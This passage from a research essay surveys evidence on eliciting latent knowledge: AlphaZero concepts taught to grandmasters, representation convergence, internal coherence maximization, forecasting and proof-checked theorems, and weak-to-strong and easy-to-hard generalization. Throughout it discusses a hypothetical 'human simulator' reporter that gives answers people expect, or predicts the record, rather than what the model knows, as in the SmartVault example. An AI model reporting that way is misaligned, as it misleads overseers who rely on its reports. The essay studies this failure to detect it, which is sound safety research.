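| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king slightly exposed, which let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

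The statistical evidence is weak. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. There was also no control group for the grandmasters. In the test with an AI student, which did have a control, the student improved much less when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong are less prone to this. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

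The AlphaZero study avoids two weaknesses of the experiments on language models. AlphaZero was not trained on any writing about chess, so it could not have been repeating an expert. It was also never trained to predict people, so the method was unlikely to find a representation of human opinion by mistake. The researchers selected patterns in the network's activations without using human labels, and these patterns apparently helped some of the best players in the world find moves they had been missing.

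The result is much less informative about reporting. The method produces a direction and a set of example positions but no description in words. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the concepts and warned that these might not have captured them fully. They also note that any description in existing words will sound like existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They avoided the problem by letting the grandmasters learn from examples, which works when the aim is to choose better moves, but the owner of the SmartVault needs an answer to a question.

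The concepts may also have been fairly close to human ones. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but their combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the concepts lie at the frontier of human understanding. Their filters favored such concepts by discarding any that another network could not learn from examples. The method could also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction. A messy mismatch of the kind Christiano and colleagues feared would probably have failed both requirements.

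The test took its correct answers from AlphaZero, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, because self-play rewarded AlphaZero for winning, which makes its moves good evidence of what it has learned. But if developers graded people's beliefs about the diamond by whether they matched a reporter's answers, a high score would show that the reporter was persuasive, whether or not it was right.

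### Do capable models arrive at the same concepts?

Translation would be easier if capable systems tended to develop the same concepts regardless of what they learned from. One reader asked Burns whether truth might be such a concept. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even when some learn from images and others from text, because the representations all approach the same underlying structure of the world.

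A later paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim, because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity between models. When they compare the overall pattern of similarities among all the items in a set, the growth in similarity with model size largely disappears after statistical calibration. However, larger models still increasingly agree on which items are each item's nearest neighbours. For example, two models may both place a cow near a horse without arranging animals and vehicles in the same way overall.

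Agreement about neighbours would help a reporter, because if the predictor groups together all the situations in which the diamond is safe, a few labelled examples might be enough to identify the group. But the group would have to exclude situations in which the thief has taped up a photograph, and similarity measured on ordinary images gives little evidence about whether it does.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concludes that they converge in how they represent their input but not in how they reason about it. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species while the systems that use vision to plan and act differ greatly. If this is right, two models could represent the same footage alike and still differ in how they represent what happened off camera. Untrained models were also more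 similar to each other than trained ones were, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, so some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design rather than from what they learned about the world.

For a reporter, similarity to people matters more than similarity between models. Researchers study this by comparing a model's activations with recordings of brain activity from people who saw or read the same material. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found that models that performed better were also more brain-like. The correlation between performance and similarity to the brain was 0.77 for language models on a test of following instructions and 0.53 for vision models on ImageNet. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vision models, which also became more like one another as they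 improved. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues the opposite.

The trend may not continue as models improve. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that language models with 3 billion parameters matched brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, so the larger models were more capable but not more brain-like. The training data matter too. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that the most brain-like models were the largest ones trained on the most human-centric images. A model that learned mainly from trial and error, or from instruments that record things people never see, might resemble us less. All these studies used images or text that people can understand, so they could not measure how a model represents something that nobody understands.

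Convergence would not guarantee truth either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures do not by themselves show that models represent reality, since a shared structure may reflect a spurious correlation. For example, two vision models might both identify cows partly by the pasture in the background, and people might make the same mistake.

Chess provides some evidence that a model's concepts can diverge from human ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the center, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. The probes were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent. Guessing would achieve about 50 percent. They also tested the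 probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy at recognising a knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to dislodge, fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. The network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so this drop may partly reflect weaker play.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. But they compared layers within one network rather than comparing weaker networks with stronger ones. Layers near the output may discard information that the network has already used to choose its move. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes were most reliable on middle layers, even though the questions and answers they used were entirely human. Human concepts could therefore fade from the last layers of a chess network even if its play depended on them.

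## Questions no person can answer that can still be graded

Records, later events and mechanical checks can provide an answer key even when no person knows the answer. Researchers have used all three to grade models on questions that human experts can't answer, but seldom to test whether a model reports what it knows.

### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Some questions have recorded answers that people can't reliably work out from the evidence at hand. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used blog posts by people who had stated their gender. They paired a post by a man with a post by a woman and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five annotators got 60 percent of 100 test examples right, where guessing would get 50 percent.

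Wen and colleagues wanted to know how well a language model could do without human labels. In their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), the model labels a set of examples itself. A search program looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its proposed label, and P is the probability the model gives that label after reading all the other examples with their labels. The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, because the model can then easily guess each label from the rest. The number α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions.

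The illustration has four claims. Two say that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse, and the other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. If the labels consistently mark honesty and correct code as more harmless, a model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, for a total of 4 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and the model gives each one even odds, the total is 4 × log 0.5 ≈ −2.77. Labelling all four claims true would also make the labels easy to predict, but the score penalizes this because lying and honesty cannot each be more harmless than the other.

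Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start.

The model reached 80 percent accuracy on the blog posts with ICM's labels, the same as with correct labels, and did worse with the annotators' labels. The bloggers knew their own gender, but the annotators could not reliably tell it from the posts. A reporter that gave these annotators' answers would have scored about 60 percent, so the result is evidence against that kind of human simulator. It is weaker evidence against a simulator of better readers, because an expert on prose style might have done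 much better than these five annotators.

Like contrast-consistent search, ICM can find only patterns that the model already treats as important. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by imagining someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asking a model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The question in the blog test, by contrast, named gender, a concept that appears throughout the model's training text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, that ICM also cannot handle long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once.

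Mutual predictability can also reward labels for supporting one another when the model has little evidence for any of them. Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent chance to two claims both being true and a 50 percent chance to both being false. Given either label, it can predict the other with probability 1, so labelling both claims true scores log 1 + log 1 = 0, the highest possible score. Two unrelated claims that each have a 90 percent chance of being true, according to the model, score only 2 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.21, even though the chance that both are true is higher, at 81 percent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability to the easily computed approximations that statisticians use in place of a full joint probability, and here the approximation is poor. A group of popular misconceptions that support one another could score well for the same reason.

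Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later examined which parts of ICM made it work. They found that a much simpler procedure did almost as well as correct labels. The model labels some examples, a program removes the contradictions, and the model uses the results as a guide for labelling more. On the blog posts, no method had much room to improve, because the model was right about 75 percent of the time when simply asked and about 78 percent with correct labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65 percent for simply asking, and differences in the wording and spacing of the prompts may explain part of the gap.

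When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the blog posts, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65 percent and then fell to about 60 percent. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped the run at the peak, but the method is meant for questions where nobody has them.

The model was therefore better than the annotators before anyone applied a special method. The blog posts are a good example of a model being right where people are not, but they are a poor test of reporting because what the model already said hardly differed from what it could say. Shrivastava and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect such simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, since the methods may fail where a prominent and consistent human belief is false.

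### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 173,819 of these photographs to predict whether the patient was male or female. It was correct for 86.5 percent of new photographs from the same research database, and for 77 percent of those that specialists had rejected as too poor to use.

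Specialists did not know that the retina held information about a patient's sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from retinal photographs any better than chance. But researchers have since used a network to find distinguishing features and taught a group of ophthalmologists to look for them, which improved the doctors' performance considerably.

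The answer key came from a health registry, with corrections by some patients. For one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the patient's genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, and the researchers counted it as an error. The network had an even chance of matching by luck, so the case proves nothing about its ability, but it shows that grading against a record can count an arguably right answer as wrong.

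Checking the answers against the records also revealed a drop in accuracy that an ophthalmologist could not have noticed from the answers alone. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the network's accuracy fell to 78.6 percent. It was correct for 85.4 percent of patients whose fovea, the center of the retina, was healthy, but only 69.4 percent of those with disease there.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues studied a similar case in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, networks can identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans of several parts of the body. Radiologists do no better than chance. Nobody knows how the networks do it, though differences in general health between groups may contribute. Hiding parts of the image reduces the networks' accuracy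 but does not eliminate it.

Korot and colleagues trained their network on correct answers, so it never had to choose between the truth and what a doctor would say. To test reporting, an experimenter would have to keep the registry's records of patients' sex out of training. A model could first learn from unlabelled photographs and ordinary text. Doctors would then train a reporter on things they can see, such as bleeding or a hole in the retina. The experimenter would ask the reporter about the patient's sex and grade its answers against the registry. Christiano's French experiment has the same design, with tone in place of sex.

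The human simulator would be easy to detect in this test. Ophthalmologists know that they cannot answer the question, so a reporter that imitated them would say so or guess. A reporter that imitated the owner of the SmartVault would give a confident false answer, which is harder to recognise as an imitation.

### Results that the experts did not expect

Experts have opinions about how scientific experiments will turn out, but they are often wrong. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) altered 200 abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers, so that each reported a substantially different result. They then tested whether 171 neuroscientists and 15 language models could pick out the real version. The neuroscientists were right 63.4 percent of the time and the models 81.4 percent on average.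 Among the fifth of human answers from people with the most expertise on the topic, 66.2 percent were right.

The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also had trouble with different items than the experts did. The correlation between two models' difficulty rankings averaged 0.75, but the correlation between a model's rankings and the experts' was only 0.15. A model that had merely learned to predict what a neuroscientist would choose should have had trouble with the same items as the neuroscientists.

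Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the two versions of each abstract and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, instead of asking it which was real. This reveals information in the model's predictions without relying on a report. Versions of the models tuned for conversation did slightly worse than the originals, and the researchers suspect that the tuning interferes with scientific inference.

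An experimenter could test reporting better by training the models on neuroscientists' answers to other questions, then asking them the same 200 questions directly. If a model's text probabilities still favored the real result 81 percent of the time, but its stated answers were right only 63 percent of the time and shared the neuroscientists' errors, that would be strong evidence that the model had the information and instead reported the answer the neuroscientists would give.

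Such a difference may show up in models' statements about their own confidence. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between the two texts' probabilities, and found that models were right more often when the gap was large. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to state their confidence and to judge whether an outcome was predictable without running the experiment. On 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology, models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by newer ones, were right 14 to 26 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for human experts. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however confident they said they were, while the experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered predictable.

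The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast may have nothing to do with reporting. The models in the second study may have had no information about which of their predictions were good. Measuring both kinds of confidence on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 percent of the time, even with access to earlier papers. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 past comparisons, it was right 77 percent of the time on newer ones.

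The researchers also gave 45 comparisons in language processing to 25 experts, who worked in groups of five and voted. The experts were right on 48.9 percent and the trained system on 64.4 percent. The difference is only seven comparisons, so this result is weaker evidence than the neuroscience one. The system was right 63.6 percent of the time on ideas from 35 projects whose results had never been public.

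Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering brought no benefit. Its accuracy was about 48 percent, compared with 77 percent when it learned to give only the verdict. Wen, Si and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the reasoning, which GPT-4.1 itself had written when it was barely better than guessing. So in this case the more accurate answers contained only a choice between two options, with no reasoning an expert could examine.

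*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses unpublished laboratory work so that models cannot find the answers online. Its 16 private tasks include ranking ten electrolyte solutions by conductivity and ranking variants of an antibody by how strongly they bind to their target. Of the 13 combinations of models and software tested, 12 did significantly better than random. On another 100 tasks from published papers, the best combination had an average rank correlation of 0.478 with the measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The researchers chose many of those published tasks partly for their difficulty. They gave no human score for comparison.

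The systems' answers correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the experimental results (0.33). Tu and colleagues found that the systems relied on similar rules of thumb, such as assuming that an outcome rises steadily with some property of the material. A good part of the agreement on these questions was therefore shared error, which matters for proposals to replace an answer key with agreement between models, including Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction scheme.

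### Asking before the answer exists

In each of these studies, somebody already knew the result, even if only the laboratory that ran the experiment. With questions about the future, nobody knows the answer when the model makes its prediction.

AI systems have recently matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records and are unlike the novel problems decision-makers face.

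*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These questions are less useful for testing a reporter if the best human forecasters do about as well as the model, because a best-human simulator will then score about as well as a direct translator. Questions about experiments would be more informative in fields where models already predict results better than experts.

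An experimenter could use such questions in a dated test:

1. Choose questions that are still open, and have labelers answer them.
2. Train a reporter on the labelers' answers, record its own answers, and make no further changes.
3. Train a second copy of the model on the true outcomes of similar questions from the past, and record its answers to the open questions.
4. When the questions are settled, grade the labelers, the reporter and the second copy.

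The second copy is the strong ceiling. If the labelers are right on 60 percent of the questions, the reporter on 66 percent and the second copy on 75 percent, the reporter's PGR is 0.4.

The test needs many questions. With 200, the reporter's score of 66 percent would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so luck could account for much of its lead over the labelers. With 2,000, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. Individual answers about the future are also weak evidence of honesty, because even when a model honestly and correctly gives events a 70 percent chance, about three in ten of them will not happen.

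Setting questions before the events happen avoids a common problem with tests on past events, which is that the model may already have seen the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, describes how search engines can misdate pages, so a model asked to "predict" an old event may read about its outcome. It also notes that researchers can be mistaken about when a model's training data end.

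The dated test is slow, however, and it covers only questions that the world will eventually settle in public.

### Theorems that a program can check

Mathematical proofs can be graded without the same wait. A proof checker is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and verifies each step against fixed rules of logic. It can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and the result does not depend on what mathematicians expect.

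AI systems produced several such theorems in 2026. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of continuous transformation) on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

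A week earlier, OpenAI had proved that computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes about n√(log n) operations for n data points in the usual model of linear circuits, and that no method can do better. The standard algorithm needs a number of operations proportional to n log n. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, although constant factors also affect the actual number of operations. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) describes the result, which has a machine-checked proof in the formal language Lean.

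Sometimes a simple calculation is enough to check an answer. The Jacobian conjecture is that a map defined by polynomials must have a polynomial inverse if a determinant formed from its derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is very quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. One way to verify such a counterexample is to calculate the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place.

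No mathematician could have supplied these answers in advance. By contrast, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems that form an ordinary gradeable gap, since the mathematicians who submitted them had unpublished proofs. About 30 referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

A system that finds a proof no person had found must be able to do more than repeat what the best-informed person would say. But finding a proof is different from reporting a fact the system already knows. A model may try many approaches and discover the answer only near the end of a long search. At the start, it may have had no information about the answer or favored the wrong one. The proof shows what the model can work out, but not whether it had any latent knowledge to elicit before the search.

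If a model says that a theorem is true and supplies a proof that passes the checker, people don't need to trust the model's honesty. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. The reporting problem arises when a model has an answer but can't give evidence that people or their tools can check.

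Researchers could still use proof checkers to test reporting if they asked their questions before any search for proofs or counterexamples. They could train a reporter on mathematicians' opinions about one set of conjectures, ask it whether each of several hundred open conjectures outside that set is true, and grade its answers as proofs and counterexamples appeared. Mathematicians are sometimes confident but wrong, so a reporter that imitated them would make recognisable mistakes. One weakness is that the first conjectures to be settled would probably be easier than those that remained open.

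A stricter version would make sure the model has the answer. One copy of a model would search for proofs, and the experimenter would train a second copy on those that passed the checker, without letting anyone read them. Mathematicians who had not seen the proofs would then label some conjectures, getting some wrong, and the second copy would learn to answer from their labels. On conjectures that were neither labeled nor settled in earlier literature, its answers would show whether it reported what it had learned from the proofs or what mathematicians believed. No human would need to know the correct answers until the grading was over.

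### When the key becomes training data

Developers have little practical reason to run such tests on questions with plentiful answer keys, because they can train on the keys instead. Korot and colleagues did this with health records, and Wen, Si and colleagues did it with the results of past experiments. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites several projects that train forecasting models on real outcomes, including one that generates rewards continuously as events occur. A developer can likewise reward a model for every proof that passes a checker.

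Training on an answer key avoids the conflict between the true answer and the labelers' answer, because the true answer is the label. But it makes it harder to tell whether the model is reporting what it already knew or learning something new. Shrivastava and colleagues found that increasing the number of correct labels from about 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around 10 points, while the methods without labels mostly failed to improve. They concluded that the larger training runs probably taught the model new things. The same could be true of GPT-4.1's rise from 51.9 to 77 percent after training on 6,000 examples.

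The questions that remain are the ones that nothing can check, which are also the ones for which people most need an honest reporter.

Training on recorded outcomes could produce a new kind of wrong reporter, a model that predicts what the record will contain. Its answers would differ from the truth only when the record is wrong, which is rare for elections, experiments and health data. Predicting the record is also a simpler rule than telling the truth only when somebody will be able to check. A model that follows this rule would pass the dated test on every question whose outcome is recorded correctly. But if a thief had taped a photograph over the SmartVault's camera, the model would answer that the diamond is safe, because it would predict that the log will list the diamond as present.

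## Reasons to think results carry over

Experimenters can use records, later events and proof checkers to grade some answers that no person could have supplied. No one can grade a report about a theft that leaves no trace in the SmartVault, so anyone who wants to trust a reporter about such a theft has to argue from its results on other questions.

### Methods that never see a human label

Collin Burns made one such argument in 2022 when explaining the thinking behind contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that looks for truth without labels. Human labels are mostly right on questions people can answer and often wrong on questions they can't. CCS avoids this obvious difference between the two kinds of question because it uses no labels. It does the same calculation for a statement about cats as for one about a protein nobody has studied. Burns therefore thought that the method's success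 on ordinary questions could be meaningful evidence about how it would do on superhuman ones.

Training on human labels can give a different result once the human answer, h(q), stops matching the model's own, m(q). The CCS loss contains neither term, so its formula stays the same when the two answers differ.

The activations may change, however, because the model learned them from human text. Christiano liked Burns's argument but had this reservation about applying it to language models. Burns saw part of the problem and avoided methods that rely on a language model's output, since GPT-3's output is a prediction of what people would write. Internal coherence maximization, which has a model predict labels from one another, would fail that standard. But the activations a probe reads come from the same training as the output. If models of the time had only one feature resembling truth, roughly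 what a human would say, then CCS had only one candidate to find when researchers tested it. The model they would use it on might also represent its own beliefs, and CCS would then have to find the right one of two candidates.

Christiano also thought that label-free methods were mainly useful for checking results. He argued that adding whatever labels are available should only make a method more likely to work, but a method that needs labels to do well has probably overfitted. Burns largely agreed. On this view, researchers can train a method without labels, then use the labels they have to test whether it worked. This protects against overfitting to the labels, but the labels still cover only questions that somebody can answer.

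The altered neuroscience abstracts would allow a better test of the objection. Language models assigned a higher probability to the real version much more often than neuroscientists picked it. An experimenter could run a label-free probe on the same pairs. If the probe did about as well as the text probabilities without sharing the neuroscientists' errors, it would have found something other than expert opinion, even though people wrote all the models' training text. If it did no better than the neuroscientists and made the same errors, the objection would look much stronger.

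### Extending a trend

Another argument, which doesn't depend on avoiding labels, is that if a method keeps working as the gap between supervisor and student widens, perhaps researchers can extend the trend beyond human ability. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues suit this purpose because their models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With ordinary training on a weak model's labels, the share of the gap that students recovered depended heavily on the task.

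| Task | PGR with very weak supervisors | PGR in favorable cases | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | above 20% | often above 50% | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 | above 40% | falls |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | about 10% | rarely above 20% | little change |

Only the language results show the trend that the argument depends on. The poor results on preferences matter more in practice, because developers train chatbots with models that predict which replies people prefer. PGR on this task reached only 30 to 40 percent, even when the researchers added training on the text of the replies and used the answer key to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They left open why the language tasks went so much better.

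PGR can also overstate how much a student gained from training, because it compares the student with its supervisor and ignores what the student could do before. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 percent, the untrained student 72, the trained student 75 and the ceiling 80. PGR is 15/20, or 0.75, but training added only three of the eight points between the untrained student and the ceiling. In chess, some large students that learned from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models with no training on puzzles.

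If a method works across small gaps but not large ones, developers could take several small steps. Burns and colleagues tried this and called it bootstrapping. In chess, a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. With two models between the smallest and the largest, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences. The researchers could use an answer key to confirm that each step had helped in chess, but nobody could notice a step that went wrong once a chain had passed beyond human ability.

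The trend may not have to extend very far. Burns and colleagues describe a plan to align a moderately superhuman model and have it do the research needed to align more capable ones. They suggest, as an example, that this might require bridging a gap of no more than four orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is within the range they tested. But human labelers differ from small language models, and nobody knows how much compute a human labeler corresponds to.

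### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy-to-hard experiments remove the complication of wrong labels. The experimenter trains a model on easy questions with correct answers and tests it on harder ones, much as people might label only the questions they are sure about. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured success by the supervision gap recovered:

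(accuracy after easy training − accuracy with no training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with no training)

All three accuracies are for the hard questions. A score of 100 percent means that the model learned as much from easy examples as it would have from hard ones.

Hase and colleagues used questions from school science, university science, trivia and mathematical word problems, and divided the questions into easy and hard by measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They mainly used Llama-2-70B and usually showed it only eight or ten worked examples. Easy examples recovered between 70 and 100 percent of the gap. On university science, recovery stayed near 100 percent for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

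They suggest that a few easy examples encourage a model to answer correctly using knowledge it already has, and that this works about equally well whatever the difficulty. To test whether the models were just learning the format, they tried trivially simple examples in the same format as the real questions. Accuracy depended on how hard the examples were, so the models were learning more than the format. When 10 percent of the labels on easy science questions and 20 percent of those on hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard ones did.

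Recovery did decline when the gap became large. On university science questions, it was 74 percent after examples from eighth-grade science and 57 percent after examples from third-grade science, which is still high for examples that an eight-year-old could answer. But Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions and answers during pretraining.

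The results for chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues used puzzles that a chess website rates by how well people solve them. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on the full range and on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Training raised average accuracy over the full range, but on the hardest puzzles the trained models did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

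The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more, well above the cutoff, before it disappeared. Someone who tested only up to 1500 would have seen that training on easy puzzles helped with harder ones, and might have expected it to help at 2000 too. The rating is an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because it describes the whole puzzle while they had to find only the first move, and because puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models.

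Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, replaced human ratings with a measure based on the past answers of thousands of language models. They assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and one that is two units more able has an 88 percent chance. They estimated both quantities from the record of right and wrong answers, then sorted each of six benchmarks into ten groups of increasing difficulty.

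They trained models on one group at a time and compared them with the same models before this training. The training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. It helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes made results worse. On a broad academic benchmark, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the range. Larger models were more accurate overall but showed the same pattern. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found something similar with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones, but models trained on harder problems could still solve the easy ones.

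Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization, partly because their hard questions included many that models find easy. Differences in the models and training may also explain the conflicting results. Hase and colleagues mainly tested a model without instruction training and gave it only a few examples, which may have drawn out ability that the model was not yet using. Kordi and colleagues started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions and adjusted all their parameters over five passes through the data. Those models probably had less unused ability and more to lose from training on a narrow range of questions. If so, the disappointing results are better evidence of what heavy training can damage than of whether light training can get a model to report what it knows.

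### Where a trend could break

The main objection to extending any of these trends is that they may break where human knowledge ends. Up to that point, a model has usually read text by people who knew the answers, and experts can supply correct labels. Beyond it, the model may lose both at once. The third-grade experiment goes beyond what its imagined labelers know, but the model's training text continues well past third grade, so the result is little evidence of what happens when that text is missing too.

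To extend a trend, researchers also need to know how much harder the new questions are. Recovery fell by 17 points over five school grades, but nobody knows how many grades separate university science from a question that no scientist has answered. Kordi and colleagues' difficulty scale can't measure that gap because it requires knowing which answers were right. Measures such as a question's length or its expected number of reasoning steps don't need an answer key, but they found that most human measures of difficulty were barely related to how difficult questions were for models. The correlation with the number of steps was 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

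In experiments, training a model on a weaker model's labels has already failed on questions that people can easily answer. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, considered labelers who are both weak and working on unfamiliar material, such as a radiologist reading scans from a new kind of machine. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions for a stronger model to learn from. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor.

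The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and lets the strong model learn how much weight to give each one. In most cases the strong model gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, without being told which it was. When the material was unfamiliar, RAVEN beat the best alternative by 55 percent on image classification and 57 percent on text classification. But it begins by training on examples where all the weak models agree. If a photograph of the diamond were taped over the camera, human labelers would also agree that the diamond was safe, so starting with such examples could build in a shared mistake.

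Theory also gives reasons to expect sudden changes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple student network that learns from an even simpler teacher. When data are scarce, the student fits noise, and the paper derives how the amount of data determines whether this is harmless or harmful. When data are plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments on language models in which adding more labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. These changes depend on the amount of data, not on the limits of human knowledge, but they show that a method can improve steadily for a while and then fail.

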